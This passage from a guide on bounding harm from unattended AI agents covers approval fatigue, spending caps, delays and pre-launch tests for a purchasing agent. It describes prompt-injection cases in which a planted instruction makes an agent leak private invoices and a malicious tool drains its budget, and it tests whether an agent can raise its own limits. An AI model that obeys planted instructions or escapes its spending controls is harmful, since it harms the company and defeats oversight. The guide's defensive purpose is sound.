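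This control limits who receives a message, but not what the message contains. The supplier who would ship $30,000 of goods based on an email is almost certainly on the list of permitted recipients. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give another example, in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the email tool are both permitted, but the file contains the invoice details the user wanted to keep private.

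One monitor records which data went into each file and compares this with the user's original instruction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was set to block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, but nothing limits the harm that the remaining 5% can do.

Fixed templates restrict an agent further. An agent that can fill in only a product number and a quantity has little room to disclose a secret or promise anything unusual, and the software can cap the quantity. But the agent also can't negotiate or answer an unexpected question.

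### A delay before the action takes effect

The company can undo changes to records it controls, but nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment. The company can instead delay these actions, for example by holding each email for an hour so that staff can cancel it if they spot a problem in that time.

Holding every message for an hour delays the legitimate ones too, and it protects only if someone checks the held messages during that hour. A rate limit helps by keeping their number manageable. At 10 messages a minute, 600 could be waiting by the end of the hour, and nobody would read them all. If the limit is 20 an hour and each message takes 33 seconds to check, an employee can get through them in 11 minutes.

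If the one-hour delay ends while everyone is asleep, the message goes out before anyone has reviewed it. The software can pause the clock outside working hours, or it can drop any message that nobody has released, which turns the delay into a requirement for human approval.

### How carefully people review approvals

Human approval is useful where the other controls don't fit, because a person can recognise kinds of harm that the tools' designers didn't foresee. But it bounds the harm only if the person refuses every dangerous request, and recent evidence suggests that people miss many of them.

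The largest test comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check, which became the default for most individual and team plans. In the test, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

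Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most probably concern routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the fall during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

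Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) report the same habit of clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Some users turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

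People outside the software industry did better in Yan's study, but not well enough for their approval to reliably limit the harm an agent could do. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Of the 34 people in this group, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

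Another group in the study set standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was even lower, about 20 percentage points below that of the group that reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved 133 of 199 excessive requests. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. No participant had real money or data at stake.

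Better approval prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the decisions were about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
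| Details, original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each kind of prompt. Unsafe requests are much rarer in real work than the one in two these volunteers saw, so reviewers there may be less alert.

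Even if the reviewer approves only 24.2% of unsafe requests, an agent that makes five different ones has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.758⁵) of getting at least one approved, assuming each decision is independent. The software should therefore stop the agent after one or two refusals rather than let it rephrase the request.

An automated check is faster than a person and doesn't get tired, but it also puts no upper limit on the harm an allowed action can do. The check in Anthropic's study let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, so combining the check with their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In a separate test with deliberately difficult attacks, the check still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

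Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits its results if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to think. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people do object when they have a larger decision to consider.

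The purchasing agent's company could require human approval only for orders on invoice, new email addresses and contracts. If these come up a few times a week, an extra minute for each adds little work. The approval prompt should show the total commitment and whether anyone can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends. For contracts on a supplier's own terms, a missed renewal clause or penalty could cost far more than the stated price, and no undo period would help. The company should let the agent prepare those contracts but give it no means of signing them.

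## Choosing the numbers and testing the limits

Nobody has yet justified the purchasing agent's cap of $40 a day. It could be low enough to stop good work, or high enough to let the company lose more than it needs to. To choose a better number, the company can measure what the agent normally spends and set the cap near the top of that range. The company can then check that it can bear the worst loss, and weigh that loss against the cost of interrupting the agent.

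### Measuring normal use

Average spending is a poor guide to setting a cap. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a small share of runs use far more tokens than the rest. Anthropic says its coding agent costs business customers about $13 per developer per day of use, and less than $30 for 90% of users. It advises companies to start with a small pilot group because costs vary widely. Spending varies even more between companies. Mint cites figures from Ramp, a corporate-card provider, showing that the top 1% of its customers by AI spending per employee spend about $7,450 per employee a month, while the median customer spends $11.

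Suppose the company runs its purchasing agent for 20 working days under a high temporary cap and records what the model account costs each day. These invented figures are in order of size:

$9, $10, $11, $11, $12, $12, $13, $13, $14, $14, $15, $15, $16, $17, $18, $19, $21, $24, $29, $34

The average is $16.35. Before using the list, staff should find out what happened on the $34 day. If the agent was stuck in a retry loop, they should remove that day, or the cap will partly reflect the fault. If it was restocking for a busy month, they should keep the figure. If the temporary cap stopped the agent on any day, that day's figure is only a minimum for what the work needed. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against attacks that run up an agent's token use, and sets its budgets only from runs that software has verified as complete.

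A new kind of task has no past costs on which to base a budget. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial run can help predict what a new coding task will cost.

### Setting the cap from the upper range

| Daily cap | Days it would have stopped the agent, out of 20 | Most the model account can cost over a 60-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 7 | $64 |
| $25 | 2 | $100 |
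| $30 | 1 | $120 |
| $40 | 0 | $160 |
| $80 | 0 | $320 |

The weekend figures are four times the daily cap, because the 60 hours from Friday at 8 p.m. to Monday at 8 a.m. include parts of four days.

A cap equal to the highest recorded day would still stop the agent sometimes. If the next day is like the first 20, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being the most expensive of them all, so a $34 cap would stop good work about once a month. Chen and colleagues use a general version of this reasoning. With *n* observations in order of size, and a share α of cases that the owner is willing to see exceed the cap, they take the observation at position

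(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 20 days and α = 5%, that is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to the 20th value, $34. For α = 1%, it is the 21st value, which doesn't exist, so the company would need at least 99 days of records to set a cap that ordinary work exceeds only 1% of the time. Measuring each task separately produces observations faster. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to telling a model how many tokens it may use, suggests starting from the 99th percentile of use per task. Either way, the percentage holds only while the work stays the same. Chen and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for their full method.

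If the company's proxy reserves money before each call, the cap must also leave room for the reservations. Suppose the $34 day ended with eight calls running at once, each reserving $0.60 and costing $0.12. Just before they finished, the proxy had recorded $33.04 of settled spending and $4.80 of reservations, a total of $37.84. With a $34 cap, it would have refused seven of those calls, although the day's work cost only $34. Chen and colleagues therefore set budgets from the peak, including the reservation for the next call. Here, a $40 cap would leave just over $2 to spare.

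Percentiles work less well for the card, because a monthly cap gives only 12 observations a year. The company can instead add up the purchases it expects in a busy month and allow a margin for price changes.

### Comparing the cap with losses and interruptions

The owner should decide how much the company can afford to lose before looking at what the agent normally spends, or the usual spending will start to look affordable. If the worst loss possible under the cap is too large, the company has to lower the cap, even though that stops some good work. If ordinary work alone costs more than the company can afford to lose, no cap can both allow that work and keep losses affordable, so a person will have to approve the larger tasks.

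Below that ceiling, the company can compare the cost of interruptions with the extra money at risk. Suppose each stop costs $150 (also an invented figure) in staff time and late orders. A $30 cap would have stopped the agent on one day in 20, or about 12 times a year, at a cost of $1,800. Raising the cap to $40 adds at most $40 to the loss from a runaway weekend. If the higher cap avoids all those stops, the lower one would save money only if the company had more than 45 runaway weekends a year.

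For the card, the same comparison may support a tighter limit. Raising the monthly cap from $1,000 to $5,000 puts another $4,000 at risk, while a refused purchase may take up only a few minutes of somebody's time.

### Caps that companies use

Many companies now cap AI use, but the caps described in press reports limit employee spending. None of these reports mentions a company that set its cap by estimating what a faulty or hijacked agent could do.

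Gurman reported in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* in November 2026 that Apple had cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and might lower it to $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 cap, and Apple had considered $25 for some of them. Employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment. Some employees said few colleagues used the full $300. If so, the cut may save little.

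Uber's cap is better confirmed, because a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) that each employee may spend $1,500 a month on each coding tool. The limits are separate, so an employee who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. Willison (2026) did not find that surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Since usage can change unpredictably after a budget is set, owners need to repeat their measurements.

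PMG, a US media agency, caps each employee's AI spending at $50 a day, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. If someone reaches the cap more than once, PMG may give them a larger budget or advise them to use a different model.

Over 21 working days, PMG's cap allows $1,050 and Apple's allows $4,200. Both caps would be poor defaults for an unattended agent. If Apple's cap also applies at weekends and resets at midnight, an engineer's runaway agent could spend $800 between Friday evening and Monday morning. Ramp addresses the risk of unattended work more directly. According to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, it bars staff from using the most advanced models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing.

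### For and against hard caps

Agencies that favour caps say the limits make people think about whether a task needs AI at all. John Campbell of the agency Roast told Digiday that its cap had stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive jobs that ordinary software does better. The argument against caps is that AI companies currently sell their models cheaply, so businesses should experiment before prices rise. A cap can also stop somebody in the middle of useful work.

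Brainlabs, another agency, uses what it calls checkpoints. An employee who has spent one tier's allowance shows the results to the department head, who moves the employee up a tier if the work is good. Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives each employee a token budget but lets employees approve their own increases, which makes it a soft limit.

Most of these arguments don't apply to an unattended agent. An employee who passes a soft limit may notice, slow down or explain why the work is worth the money, but an agent in a retry loop keeps spending. A hard cap is better for the agent, as long as somebody can raise it quickly when the work is going well. The cap should be in dollars rather than tokens, because a cheaper model may use many more tokens to finish the same job.

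### What happens near and at the limit

A warning gives somebody time to act before the cap stops useful work. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes alerts to administrators at 75% and 90% of an organisation's limit. Users get alerts at 75% and 95% and can ask for an increase.

The purchasing agent passed 75%, or $30, on one of the 20 recorded days, which is rare enough for staff to take the warning seriously. But an agent spending $2 a minute gets from $30 to $40 in five minutes, so this warning helps mainly on busy days. To catch a runaway agent, the company also needs an alert on the rate of spending, such as more than $5 in ten minutes.

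At the limit, the software should save the agent's work and pause it, so that a cap set too low only delays the task. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this on Anthropic's service for running agents. He gave a research agent an open-ended task and a ten-cent budget. The service checks the total only between requests to the model, so it paused the agent at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls. The agent's files and conversation stayed intact. When Avilla raised the budget to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at a total of $1.83.

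A person deciding whether to raise the cap needs to see what the agent has finished, what it spent the money on and why it needs more. Anthropic's service can also notify a separate program, which may raise the budget itself. Like automatic top-ups, those increases need a ceiling. If the program can add $20 to a $40 cap twice a day, the company should treat the cap as $80 when calculating its worst possible loss.

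### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent between two related actions can itself cause harm. Suppose the purchasing agent pays for 30 ink cartridges and reaches its model cap before it records the order. Staff see no order and buy another 30. Ordinary software can prevent this by recording each purchase when the card issuer approves it, which uses no model tokens.

Other tasks need the model in order to finish, so the company can hold back part of the budget for them. Chen and colleagues divide the total *H* into an ordinary budget and a recovery pool:

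recovery pool = ρ*H*, ordinary budget = *H* − ρ*H*

where ρ is a fraction chosen in advance. With *H* = $40 and ρ = 5%, the agent has $38 for ordinary work and $2 for recovery. The recovery pool never refills, and all interrupted tasks share it, along with a fixed number of attempts. Without those rules, an attacker could keep interrupting the agent to obtain more money for it.

Before the agent resumes, software outside it checks what happened to the interrupted action. As with a lost payment reply, the agent must not retry an action whose outcome is unknown. Total spending stays within *H* only if the controlling software and its token counts remain secure. The design doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

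### Exhausting the budget to stop the agent

A hard cap also gives an attacker a way to stop the agent, for example to make the company miss an ordering deadline. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how a malicious tool can do this by returning a long result that looks relevant. The company then pays for the model to reread that result at every later step until the budget runs out.

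In the tests, the total input in one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session. A business that runs thousands of sessions could lose much more.

A tighter cap limits the cost and makes the agent easier to stop. Across 24 workflows with the Mistral Small 4 model, the agent completed 13 under a fixed cap of ten cents and 22 when the software released more money in return for evidence of progress. The test involved one model and few tasks, so the size of the gain may differ for other agents. A company using this method would still need a fixed ceiling, because a malicious tool can return results that look like progress. Chen and colleagues have the controlling software check business records instead of relying on what the agent or a tool reports.

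Shortening the history an agent keeps also helps. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent completed only 2 when its history was deleted. With a compressed history, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

The purchasing agent's company could also divide the budget by purpose. If the agent may spend at most $5 a day reading messages from unknown senders, an attacker who uses up that $5 leaves $35 for regular orders. Staff should know how to place urgent orders themselves. Before raising the budget, they should find out what used it up, since an attacker can spend the increase too.

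### Whether agents can foresee their own costs

An agent that could predict it was going to run out of money could stop early or ask for help. Lin and colleagues' BAGEN study tested five models on this in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required web-style searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

The researchers first let each agent work without telling it to keep to a budget, and recorded what it spent. They then replayed the run one turn at a time, showing the same model the work so far. At each turn, the model either gave a range for the remaining cost or declared the task impossible within the budget. The researchers could then compare each answer with what happened in the full run.

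The models consistently underestimated costs, and the ranges they gave often missed the true cost. On successful software repairs, the true cost fell within the best model's range 44% of the time and within the worst model's 6.5% of the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating their budgets, so newer and more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem.

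The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

The warnings still had some value. Automatically ending each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the share of successful runs by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it also gave the most false alarms, calling the task impossible in 6.6% of checks on runs that succeeded. The saving was smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave a false alarm in 2.2% of such checks.

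These savings apply only to failed runs, so a company whose agent usually succeeds would save much less overall. The calculation also leaves out the cost of asking the model for an estimate at every turn. A simpler method may forecast spending about as well. In the warehouse test, projecting the total cost from the average spending rate so far was often as accurate as the models' own estimates. If the purchasing agent has spent $12 on the first four of ten similar orders, ordinary software can forecast a total of $30.

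### What telling the agent its budget adds

Telling an agent its budget can help it choose cheaper steps and write up its results before the money runs out. Anthropic offers a countdown that some Claude models can see as they work, but describes it as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may go over the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. It may also refuse the task or stop early with a partial result if the stated budget is clearly too small.

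The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each new piece of text once, while the provider charges for the whole conversation every time the software resends it. In the earlier 50-step example, the countdown would count only 100,000 of the 2.6 million tokens the model reads.

The stated budget should therefore supplement the enforced cap. The company could tell the agent to finish within $35 while its proxy enforces $40. The $5 difference gives the agent room to finish if its estimates are slightly too low. If the agent says the task is impossible, the software can pause it for a person to review. If the agent says it needs only another $2, nobody should raise the cap based on that estimate alone.

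### Tests to run before use

A limit that looks correct on a settings page may not work in practice, so the company should try to exceed each one before giving the agent real work.

| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overspending | Set a ten-cent cap and assign an open-ended research task | The agent pauses at the cap or within the expected overshoot, with its files intact |
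| Simultaneous calls | Leave $1 in the budget and start eight calls that each reserve $0.60 | One call runs; the proxy refuses seven |
| Purchase after a freeze | Freeze the card, then order something cheap | The issuer declines the purchase |
| Raising the limit | Use the agent's own login and keys to raise the cap or create another card | Every attempt fails, and the owner gets an alert |
| Lost reply | Disconnect the agent just after it sends a payment request | The software checks whether the payment went through before trying again |
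| Weekend alarm | Trigger a harmless alarm on Saturday night | Somebody stops the agent within the detection time the company assumed |

In the overspending test, staff should also compare the recorded total with the provider's bill and check the units. Anthropic's session budgets are in cents, so entering 40 for a $40 cap sets a 40-cent cap.

The card test needs a second version, in which the agent makes a small purchase just before the freeze. The seller should still be able to collect that money, and staff should see this happen before they rely on a freeze in an emergency. A test account is the safest place to start, but it may not reproduce the live system's delays, so the company should repeat both versions with a live card and a few dollars.

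To test whether an agent can raise its own limit, staff should try every login and key the agent can reach. In Avilla's demonstration, the program that started the agent could also raise or remove the budget. An agent that obtained that program's key could do the same.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes a provider, a tool or the agent's permissions. It should also repeat them every few months, since a provider can change what a limit does.

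### The completed example

The table below shows what the purchasing agent could do over an unattended 60-hour weekend if the company's proxy reserves money before each model call and its approval server keeps an exact total for the card.

| Channel | Limit | Possible overshoot | Detection time | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | $40 a day | None if cost estimates hold | 60 hours | $160 |
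| Virtual card | $200 a purchase; $1,000 a month | 15% added by sellers; no figure for charges without approval | 60 hours | $2,300 if the weekend spans two months, plus charges without approval |
| Email | 10 a minute, with bursts of 20 | None | 60 hours | No figure; up to 36,020 messages |
| Stock database | None | No figure | 60 hours | No figure |

The card's worst loss is twice the monthly cap, plus 15%. The cap is doubled because it resets between months. This figure covers only what the company pays, not any damage the goods cause. The first two rows add up to $2,460, excluding charges that sellers collect without approval. Those two limits leave some room for such charges if the company has decided it can bear a $3,000 loss, but losses in the email and database rows still have no maximum.

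Faster detection helps some channels more than others. If somebody checked the agent every 12 hours, the company could lose at most $80 from the model account between checks, because 12 hours can span two days. The agent could send at most 7,220 emails in that time. But it could still spend the card's full $1,000 monthly cap within minutes of a check, so only lowering that cap would reliably reduce the loss.
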